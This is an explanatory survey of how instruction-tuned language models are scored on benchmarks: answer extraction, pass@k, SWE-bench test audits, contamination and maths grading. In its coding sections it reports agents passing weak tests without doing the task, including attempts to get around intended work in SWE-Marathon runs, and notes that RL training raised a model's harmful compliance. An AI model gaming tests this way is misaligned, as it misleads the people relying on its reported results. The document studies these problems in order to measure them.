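# How instruction-tuned language models are scored on code, mathematics, chat, medicine, law, writing and safety

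## From a model's answer to a score

Developers make an instruction-tuned language model by pretraining it on a very large body of text, then training it further to follow requests and hold a conversation. Pretraining alone produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it gets and may follow a question with more questions. The further training usually starts with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), often continues with pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and ends with tasks whose results a program or another model can score (reinforcement learning, or RL). Researchers measure the effects of this training by running the model on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions, prompts or problems) with a rule that turns each response into a number.

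Benchmarks fall into task families, such as code, mathematics or medicine, and a study of an instruction-tuned model usually covers several. Fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another (averaging the two models' weights) may improve one ability and harm another, and a single benchmark can't show both effects. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from an open-weight coding model made by JetBrains. The RL stage raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, from 29.9% to 41.7%. It also raised the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench set that the model helped with, from 8.4% to 23.1%. The training prompts for that stage covered code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, but not safety, which may explain why the model became more willing to help with harmful requests.

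Some trade-offs are milder. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Extending the RL stage of the largest reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps added 20 points on IFBench, a test of checkable instructions, but lost 5 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Safety can also improve at one training stage and worsen at the next. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the smaller Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. For the chat variant, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after SFT, rose with DPO, then fell to 3.9% by the end of RL.

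A multiple-choice score can hide damage to a model that was already near the *chance floor*, the score that random guessing would earn. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model while compressing the data sent between GPUs. Without compression, the model scored 0.18 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With either of two earlier compression methods, it scored 0.00. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, the same two methods lowered accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.25. The chance floor on MedQA is about 0.25, so accuracy had little room to fall.

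Some studies choose their benchmarks to measure such trade-offs. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) assembled a suite to capture both the benefits and the costs of training on long reasoning. *DACE* (2026), which studies safety training, pairs every safety result with a general-capability result from the same training budget. It includes AlpacaEval 2 because multiple-choice tests cannot show whether a model has started padding its responses with disclaimers.

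### One item, five steps

Behind nearly every one of these numbers lie the same five steps: a prompt, a sampled response, extraction, comparison and averaging. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is a convenient place to watch them. As Epoch AI's *GSM8K* describes the problems, they are short stories that need several calculations and end in a single number. Here is an invented one in that style:

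> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many rolls are left?

The benchmark stores a *reference answer*, in this case 27.

An evaluation program first builds the prompt by wrapping the question in the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. It often adds an instruction about the answer's format, such as a request to finish with "Final answer:" and the number. It may also put a few solved problems before the question.

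Then the model generates a response, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is, and another caps the response's length. The cap varies widely. For GSM8K, *Ambient LLMs* (2026) allows 512 tokens and *No Second Run* (2026) allows 32,768. A response that hits the cap before its last line has no final answer. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, once used a GSM8K test that ended each response at the first colon. If a model began with "Let's work this out:", its response ended there and the grader marked it wrong. The staff had inherited the rule from a shared evaluation program. They kept it so that anyone could reproduce the scores, and because they lacked the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models at once.

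Suppose the model finishes and correctly answers, "6 trays of 12 make 72 rolls. The baker sells 45, which leaves 27 of the original 72."

Extraction means picking out the part of the response to compare with the reference answer, and here the response gets into trouble:

- The "strict" rule in XTuner, a training toolkit, wants the number after the mark `####`, which is how GSM8K's own solutions end. The response has no such mark, so the rule finds nothing.
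- Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute, took the last number in the response. That gives 72.
- *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries four patterns in order: the `####` mark, a number in a box, the phrase "the answer is", and the last standalone number. The first three fail, and the fourth gives 72 again.
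- *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) hands the question, the reference answer and the response to a second language model, which returns the extracted answer and a verdict. It would very probably return 27.

So a correct response scores zero under three of the four rules. A similar problem came up on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In *Inquiry Regarding Accuracy Calculation for GSM8K Metric*, a visitor called qwerwxy recomputed a model's accuracy from the raw outputs, got 56.25%, and asked why the published figure was so different. The staff replied that the test requires one very specific format and penalizes models that answer in any other.

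Comparing the extracted answer with the reference answer is a separate step that can also fail. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "2.00" and "2$", which a grader should treat as equal but a plain text match treats as different. Programs such as Math-Verify compare mathematical value instead of spelling. With either method, the grader usually looks only at the extracted answer. In *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, the quality of the steps before the final answer does not affect the score.

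Averaging the ones and zeros gives a percentage. The fewer items a benchmark has, the more each one changes that percentage. An AIME contest has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. HumanEval has 164 items, according to *Evals*, a benchmark catalogue from the UK's AI Security Institute, so each is worth 0.6 points. IFEval has 541 prompts, according to *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), so each is worth 0.2 points. To steady the AIME score, Ettinger and colleagues sample 32 answers to every question and average over those as well.

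Sometimes no rule can extract an answer from a response. *PetriBench* counts these responses as incorrect, while *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out. If 80 of 100 responses are right, 10 are wrong and 10 yield no answer, the first policy gives a score of 80% and the second gives 89%. The choice hardly mattered in the chatbot study, because extraction succeeded 99.9% of the time, but with a weaker model it could determine a ranking.

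Multiple-choice tests can be scored without sampling or extracting an answer. The evaluation program computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. *DACE* scores some of its tests this way. According to Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, this method is standard for models still in pretraining, but instruction-tuned models have had to write out an answer since about 2024.

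### Whose mistake it is

In the bakery example, the grader made the mistake, not the model. The *grader* is whatever applies the scoring rule, whether code, a model or a person. A *false negative* is a good response that the grader rejects, and a *false positive* is a bad response that it accepts. For example, "either 31 or 27" is a false positive because it earns full marks under the last-number rule. Both terms refer only to the grader's errors, so neither applies when the grader rejects an answer because the model got the subtraction wrong.

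Two other problems can spoil a score even when the grader works perfectly. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark items or their solutions. For example, MATH problems turned up in NuminaMath, a popular open training set. *Saturation* occurs when leading models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Lambert estimates that this mostly happens at 90 to 95%, partly because some reference answers are wrong.

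### The task families

The five steps stay roughly the same from one family to the next, but the *scoring signal* changes. This is the rule, program, model or person that turns a response into a number. Unlike an arithmetic problem, a request for a weekend plan has no single right answer. For such tasks, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists preferences, rubrics (sets of written criteria) and live comparison as the signals researchers use. A single study may need several signals. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) scores stories with rubrics, writing constraints with a program, and everyday requests with a *judge*, a language model that grades responses or chooses between two.

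| Task family | Older benchmarks | Current benchmarks | Scoring signal | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | HumanEval, MBPP | LiveCodeBench v6, SWE-bench Pro | Unit tests run on the model's program | Share of problems solved, or pass@k |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | AIME 2026, HMMT February 2026 | Match between final answer and reference answer | Accuracy |
| Checkable instructions | IFEval | IFBench | Program that tests each constraint | Share of prompts or instructions satisfied |
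| Open-ended chat | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 | Judge, or votes by people | Grade, win rate or rating |
| Medicine and law, one listed answer | MedQA, MedMCQA, LSAT questions in AGIEval | Health and law questions in MMLU-Pro | Match between chosen option and answer key | Accuracy, with a chance floor |
| Medicine and law, free answers | No standard set | HealthBench (medicine) | Judge with an expert rubric | Share of rubric points |
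| Writing | Writing prompts in MT-Bench | Creative Writing V3, Arena-Hard writing prompts | Judge with a rubric, or comparison with a baseline model | Rubric score or win rate |
| Safety | HarmBench, XSTest | SORRY-Bench, AILuminate, and still the older two | Judge or classifier that labels the response | Rates of harmful compliance and of over-refusal |

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. *Harmful compliance* is when a model gives harmful help, and *over-refusal* is when it refuses a request it should have answered. General knowledge tests such as MMLU and GPQA, which appear in almost every suite, are scored like the medical exam questions.

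Older benchmarks rarely disappear. *No Second Run*, from November 2026, still runs GSM8K and HumanEval next to AIME 2026 and LiveCodeBench v6.

### Two mixed suites

The Tülu 3 evaluation suite shows how studies scored models in 2024. Its development half, which the team consulted while training, has twelve scores. MMLU and GSM8K are scored by exact match. HumanEval uses pass@10, which gives a model ten attempts at each problem. DROP, a reading test, gives partial credit for overlapping words. AlpacaEval 2 reports how often a judge prefers the model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. The safety score is an average over six sets of prompts. For MATH, Lambert and colleagues use three methods to find the answer in a response, because models kept ignoring the requested format. Using three methods instead of one sometimes raised the same model's reported score by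 up to 10 points.

The overall score is the average of all twelve rows. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averages 65.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averages 66.5. Although these averages differ by only 1.4 points, Qwen leads by 26 points on MATH and Tülu leads by more than 10 on safety. Composite scores of this kind need much more justification than they usually get.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* uses a typical 2026 evaluation suite. It tests code with LiveCodeBench v6 and two sets of shorter programming tasks, and mathematics with AIME and a harder variant of GSM8K. The results table also has rows for tool use and knowledge, and four for conversation, including IFEval and a test of whether the model notices a false premise. HarmBench and XSTest cover safety. GPT-5.2 judges the answers in four of the rows. Every result is a percentage, but depending on the row it may be the percentage of problems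 solved, constraints met, comparisons won against an older Qwen model, or harmful requests answered. Higher is better in every row except HarmBench. The AIME score averages two contests with 60 problems in total, so the 12-point gain is about seven more problems solved.

### From worked examples to bare questions

The two suites also use different kinds of prompts. A *few-shot* prompt includes solved examples before the question, while a *zero-shot* prompt has none. Base models need the examples because they continue patterns and have never learned to answer a question on its own. For years, the customary settings were five examples for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. Instruction-tuned models don't need examples, but evaluation practice changed slowly. The development half of the Tülu 3 suite still uses 15 examples for each PopQA question, eight for GSM8K and four for MATH, but none for code, chat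 or safety prompts.

The other half, which the team held back until the end, uses no examples. The team wanted to test models roughly as people use them, and people rarely give a chatbot eight solved problems before asking their own question. Lambert and colleagues compared the two styles on 12 instruction-tuned models, using a set of mathematics questions from DeepMind. Replacing the examples with a clear instruction to reason raised Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's score from 21.2% to 54.7%. Eight models improved and four got worse, including three older Tülu models.

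Zero-shot prompts were common for instruction-tuned models by early 2025, though Lambert's claim that everyone was using them is a little strong. Ettinger and colleagues used them throughout, and *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses them for most of its tests, but *Ambient LLMs* (November 2026) still gives four examples for MATH and eight for GSM8K. A drawback of zero-shot prompts is that the model sees no solved examples of what a final answer should look like, so getting an answer that can be scored depends entirely on the written instruction and the extraction rule.

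That burden can be heavy for base models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing earns 25%. The models averaged 8.5% with a chat template and no examples, and 22.6% with examples and no template. Ignorance alone cannot explain a score as far below chance as 8.5%, and the researchers attribute it to base models often failing to follow the format.

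## Code scored by unit tests

Two correct programs may share almost no lines, so a grader can't score code by comparing it with a stored answer, as it did with the 27 rolls in the bakery problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared programs with stored solutions using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. Code benchmarks therefore run the program on unit tests, each of which calls it with a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Usually a program must pass every test to count as correct, with no partial credit.

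### One function at a time

Chen and colleagues released HumanEval with that paper. They wrote its 164 short problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the model's training code, already held solutions to many published ones. Each prompt is the first line of a Python function followed by a description. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting from zero, and gives three examples:

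- [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12
- [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] gives 9
- [30, 13, 24, 321] gives 0

The model writes the rest of the function. The grader cuts off the response where the function ends and runs it in a sandbox, a sealed environment where faulty or malicious code cannot do damage.

Suppose the model overlooks the word "odd" and adds up everything in the even positions. Its program returns 12 for the first list and 9 for the second, both correct. For the third it returns 54 instead of 0, and fails. If the tests had no list like the third one, the grader would accept the wrong program. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average, so whether a wrong program fails depends heavily on which cases its makers included.

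MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came out a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write 974 problems with three tests each. The prompt includes the tests, so a model could in principle write a program that handles only those three inputs. The team ran the solutions on further tests and found only occasional failures. Vague wording was a bigger problem. One problem, for example, asked only for "the number of squares in a rectangle". The team edited or dropped such problems to make a hand-checked set of 426. On 100 problems that appear in both sets, the same model scored 63% with the original versions and 79% with the hand-checked ones.

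*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses harder problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem has about 17 tests, which the model doesn't see. The benchmark leaves out problems with several valid outputs, because comparing a program's output with a single expected output would reject some correct answers. LeetCode keeps its tests private, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs for its problems.

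### Pass@k

Sampling is random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Drawing only k programs per problem and counting the problems with at least one success therefore gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of programs, n (they used 200), and count the c programs that pass. They then calculate the fraction of all possible choices of k programs from the n that include at least one passing program.

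There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n. A choice contains no success only if all k come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) ways for that to happen. The share of choices with at least one success is therefore:

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

If fewer than k samples fail, every choice of k samples includes a success, so the value is 1. The benchmark score is the average of this value over all problems.

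If 3 of 10 programs pass, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1, which is the share that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the formula gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The formula with combinations gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. Any k of the n programs are k independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the model's true success rate on that problem. Averaging over every possible choice of k programs leaves this expected value unchanged. Substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, an observed rate of 0.3 gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. This is equivalent to putting each program back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be counted several times among the five.

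The score depends heavily on k. Codex, the early OpenAI coding model in the paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature for one of the smaller Codex models also changed, from 0.2 at k = 1 to 0.8 at k = 100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs and only one of them has to work.

A high pass@100 is useful to someone who has tests to identify a working program, but most users have no tests and want one program. The Codex-S variant solved 77.5% of the problems when researchers used the tests to choose from 100 samples, and 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. The pass@10 for HumanEval in the Tülu 3 suite is therefore not comparable with a pass@1 from another study, even on the same 164 problems.

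### Fixing a real repository

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from such changes in 12 open-source Python projects. On GitHub, users report bugs or request features in *issues*, and developers respond with *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that often include new tests. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files and had the maintainers' approval. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each developer's fix, and kept only the tasks where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

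The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a *patch*, a set of edits to the files, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two kinds of test:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and must now pass. They check that the patch fixed the problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed on the old code and must still pass. They check that the patch broke nothing else, and the median task has 51 of them.

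A task counts as unresolved if any test in either group fails. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. That figure depended on the program around the model, which searched the repository and chose which files to show it. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% when given exactly the files that the human developer had edited. Today's models work as agents that open files and run commands themselves, but a score still depends on both the model and its agent program.

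Benchmark makers also use the human fix, or *reference solution*, to validate the tests, and they discard any test that the reference solution fails. The remaining tests can still accept incorrect programs or reject other correct ones, and auditors have found many cases of both.

Most of the work since SWE-bench has been on two successors. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 original tasks and keeping 500. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, many of which would take a professional hours or days. The public part has 731 tasks.

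### Tests that are too weak

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of incorrect code passing unit tests. One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which does not keep their order. The function passed every test because the elements in the test cases happened to come out in the right order.

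EvalPlus adds tests automatically. ChatGPT generates difficult inputs from the reference solution, and a program then makes thousands of variations on them by, for example, repeating an item in a list or adding one to a number. The reference solution supplies the expected output for each input. This raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 (by the EvalPlus paper's count) to 764. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it. The paper also reports errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, which is a problem because EvalPlus relies on them for the correct outputs.

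Contest problems have the same weakness. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) checked the tests in a large collection of contest problems against submitted programs whose correctness was known. The tests gave the wrong verdict on about 6,000 submissions. Their agent looks for an input that makes a particular program fail. The input must also obey the problem's rules, and the standard solution must handle it correctly.

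Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then looked for patches that passed every test but behaved differently from the human fix. In one case, the original bug made a geometry program wrongly reject coordinates as imaginary. The AI's patch switched off the check in that situation, so coordinates that really were imaginary could get through. Such a difference is not always an error. The team examined 77 of these patches by hand and confirmed that 28.6% were wrong, but could not settle most of the cases. They estimate that the errors missed by the benchmark inflated the resolution rates of three 2024-era agents by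 a little over 6 percentage points.

In the largest recent audit, *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) examined 4,487 attempts by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, all of which had passed their benchmark's tests. For each attempt, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote a test for each suspected violation. The reference solution had to pass the test and the attempt had to fail it. A second agent then checked that the task description asked for the tested behavior. Without this check, a test could fail a good patch for differing from the reference solution in an incidental choice, such as the wording of an error message.

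TestJack refuted 1,545 of the 4,487 passes, or 34.4%. The share of all attempts that counted as resolved dropped from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Resolution rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
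| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

DeepSWE supplied four-fifths of the refuted attempts, so it largely determines the headline figure. Without it, the share refuted would be 18.6%. DeepSWE's result is surprising because its makers wrote both the tasks and the tests from scratch to avoid weak tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate fell by 6.1 points, close to what Wang and colleagues had estimated with another method and much older models.

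The exact share is uncertain because language models determined what each description required, and some requirements are only implied. If more than half of the models skip an unstated requirement, TestJack treats the description as at fault, not the patch. This rule is sensible, but it could excuse a mistake that most models make. TestJack also has a version that audits only a sample of attempts and reuses the resulting tests on the others. On three of the benchmarks, this version refuted 1,863 attempts, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, and the full audit supported only about half of those 1,863 refutations.

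Most weak tests let honest mistakes through. They also let an agent pass without doing the task, as some of the refuted patches did. Stronger defenses don't stop agents from trying. Reviewers attacked the tests and environment of *SWE-Marathon* before its release, but *SWE-Marathon* (2026) still reports attempts to get around the intended work in 13.8% of runs. Training may encourage this, because a model rewarded for passing tests gets no reward for behavior that no test covers.

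### Tests that are too strict

TestJack looks only at passes, so it can only lower a score. Audits of failures tell a different story.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were the reason progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation of the fix. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task description did not mention.

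Some tests depend on details that the issue doesn't mention. One issue from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is a request for a component to read type hints, which specify what kind of data a variable holds. The human developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. Other tests cover problems that the task description leaves out. One pull request for the mathematics library sympy fixed three issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

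The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, though the 362 that OpenAI didn't review may include more flawed tasks. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

In November, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 Verified tasks for tests that were too strict. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable fix would pass, and flagged the task only if both models answered no. This method flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human reviews had found too strict and 4% of the tasks known to be fine. It flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public part of Pro. The 30 best agents on Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

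Flagged tasks might simply be hard, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Loosened tests can also pass bad patches. As a control, they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed there, so some of the patches in the 61% are probably incorrect too. Taken at face value, the regrading would add 33 to 60 tasks to each leading agent's total, or about 7 to 12 percentage points.

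On SWE-bench Verified, weak tests seem to raise scores by about 6 points, and strict tests seem to lower them by a similar amount or more. The two estimates come from different agents, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. But each error is at least as large as the six-month gain in scores that OpenAI was trying to explain.

OpenAI's February post recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, an independent auditor published a check of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, and urged people not to switch. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, users of a forum program should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so they don't check this. In another task, the tests reject correct programs because they come from a commit in which the developers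 mistakenly gave an "is not one of" operator the same behavior as "is one of". The developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the original tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task, working separately, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that covered too little. The engineers chose too little coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, just over a quarter of the tasks they judged broken.

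One audit found mostly leniency and the other mostly different faults, perhaps because they chose tasks differently. OpenAI's filter drew on records of failed attempts, and a test that is too lenient leaves no failure to investigate. The independent auditor chose tasks at random and read the tests. TestJack refuted 29.2% of the passes in Pro, which suggests that leniency is common there.

### Remembered fixes

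SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, which model developers also use as training data, so a model may have been trained on the human fix before it is tested. In the February audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

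Contamination and strict tests make each other worse. A model that remembers the fix has a head start even on a fair test. If the test requires a name the task doesn't mention, that model can pass from memory, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen the fix can pass only by a lucky guess.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the description and the fix, including the correct line numbers. This proves the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that exposure raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected. Contamination also appeared in Pro,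 but it was rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix there.

LiveCodeBench allows a more direct estimate because every problem has a release date, so researchers can score a model separately on problems from before and after its training data ends. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o did much worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, right after its stated cutoff. Scores for a DeepSeek model fell after August 2023, and for Mistral's Codestral after January 2024. If the contests had become harder, all three models should have dropped at the same time. Jain and colleagues also found a group of models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, that did well on HumanEval and badly on LiveCodeBench. This suggests that a HumanEval gain after fine-tuning on code exercises may not carry over to new problems.

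The evidence that familiarity raises scores is less clear for repository tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected fresh GitHub issues and reports a best score of 19.25%, when leading agents were scoring above 60% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gap must have a cause other than familiarity, because engineers had screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. Within the new benchmark, the best agent resolved 22.96% of fresh issues from the original SWE-bench repositories and 18.89% of those from other repositories, although the other repositories were generally smaller and simpler. Familiarity with the original repositories therefore seems to explain only a few points of the roughly 40-point gap between the benchmarks.

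### What a maintainer would accept

A patch can pass fair and thorough tests and still be one that maintainers would reject, since it may be long-winded, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written them.

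Maintainers disagree with one another, and their judgments sometimes change over time. To account for this, the researchers mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. After this correction, the models' merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, some for style and quality and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

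The researchers caution against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers were looking at old issues and lacked the automatic checks they would normally have. Merge rates also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but that difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only models that were the best of their time. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

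Those results depend on the assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. The researchers checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and found only one task (3.7%) where maintainers would accept a failed patch. That looks inconsistent with OpenAI's figure of 59.4%.

Both findings can be right, because the two groups sampled different tasks and counted different things. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and overly strict tests are concentrated in such tasks. The maintainers' 27 tasks came from a pilot and a later check, with no such selection. This difference matters a lot, since Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 best agents resolved, but only 5% of those that nearly all of them resolved. OpenAI also asked whether a test could reject a good patch, while the maintainers judged particular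 patches, many of which were simply bad. The maintainers' result of one task in 27 comes from a very small sample and is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. Neither finding gives the false negative rate for the whole benchmark.

### In use at the end of 2026

Developers still use both of the criticized benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February, but Yao and colleagues still call it the de facto standard for coding agents. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report published in August, a month after OpenAI's retraction, uses SWE-Bench Pro. The team modified the official environment so that agents could not look up the reference fix in it. The report also uses SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, whereas the original covers only Python.

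The newer agent benchmarks use tasks that people write specifically for them. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks across 91 repositories and five languages, with tests that should accept any working solution. SkillsBench uses community contributions and also covers work outside software engineering. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, but the average attempt uses 27 million tokens, and the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks when the benchmark came out in June.

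Studies of smaller instruction-tuned models mostly test them on single programs, because running agents in repositories is slow and expensive. They usually use LiveCodeBench v6, often alongside HumanEval and MBPP or the EvalPlus versions of these, which add more tests. The older HumanEval and MBPP sets can still show whether a model of a few billion parameters has improved or got worse, provided the study reports which tests it ran, how many samples it drew and the value of k in pass@k.

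## Mathematics scored by the final answer

Most mathematics benchmarks grade only the number or formula at the end of a response, whereas unit tests run a model's whole program. The choice of grader alone can change a model's score by almost 80 points, even though comparing two short answers sounds much easier than testing a program.

### The problems

The form of a benchmark's reference answers largely determines how hard the benchmark is to grade. GSM8K's answers are single numbers. MATH is a set of competition problems in seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and its answers include fractions, square roots, intervals and matrices. Many studies use MATH-500, a selection of 500 of these problems. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), for example, pairs it with GSM8K to cover a range of difficulty.

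Contests supply harder problems, with new ones every year. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to check and a random guess is right about once in a thousand tries. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) also accepts formulas. The *MathArena* platform (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) runs models on new contests within days of their release. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average.

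### Finding and comparing the answer

Suppose a problem asks for the perimeter of a triangle and the reference answer is 14 + 7√2. The model's response ends with `\boxed{7\sqrt{2} + 14}`, which is written in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. The `\boxed` command draws a frame around the final answer.

The grading program first extracts the answer, here by copying the contents of the box. It then normalizes the answer, which means removing formatting differences that don't change its meaning. For example, it deletes dollar signs and extra spaces, and replaces `\dfrac` (a large fraction) with `\frac` (an ordinary one). Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer.

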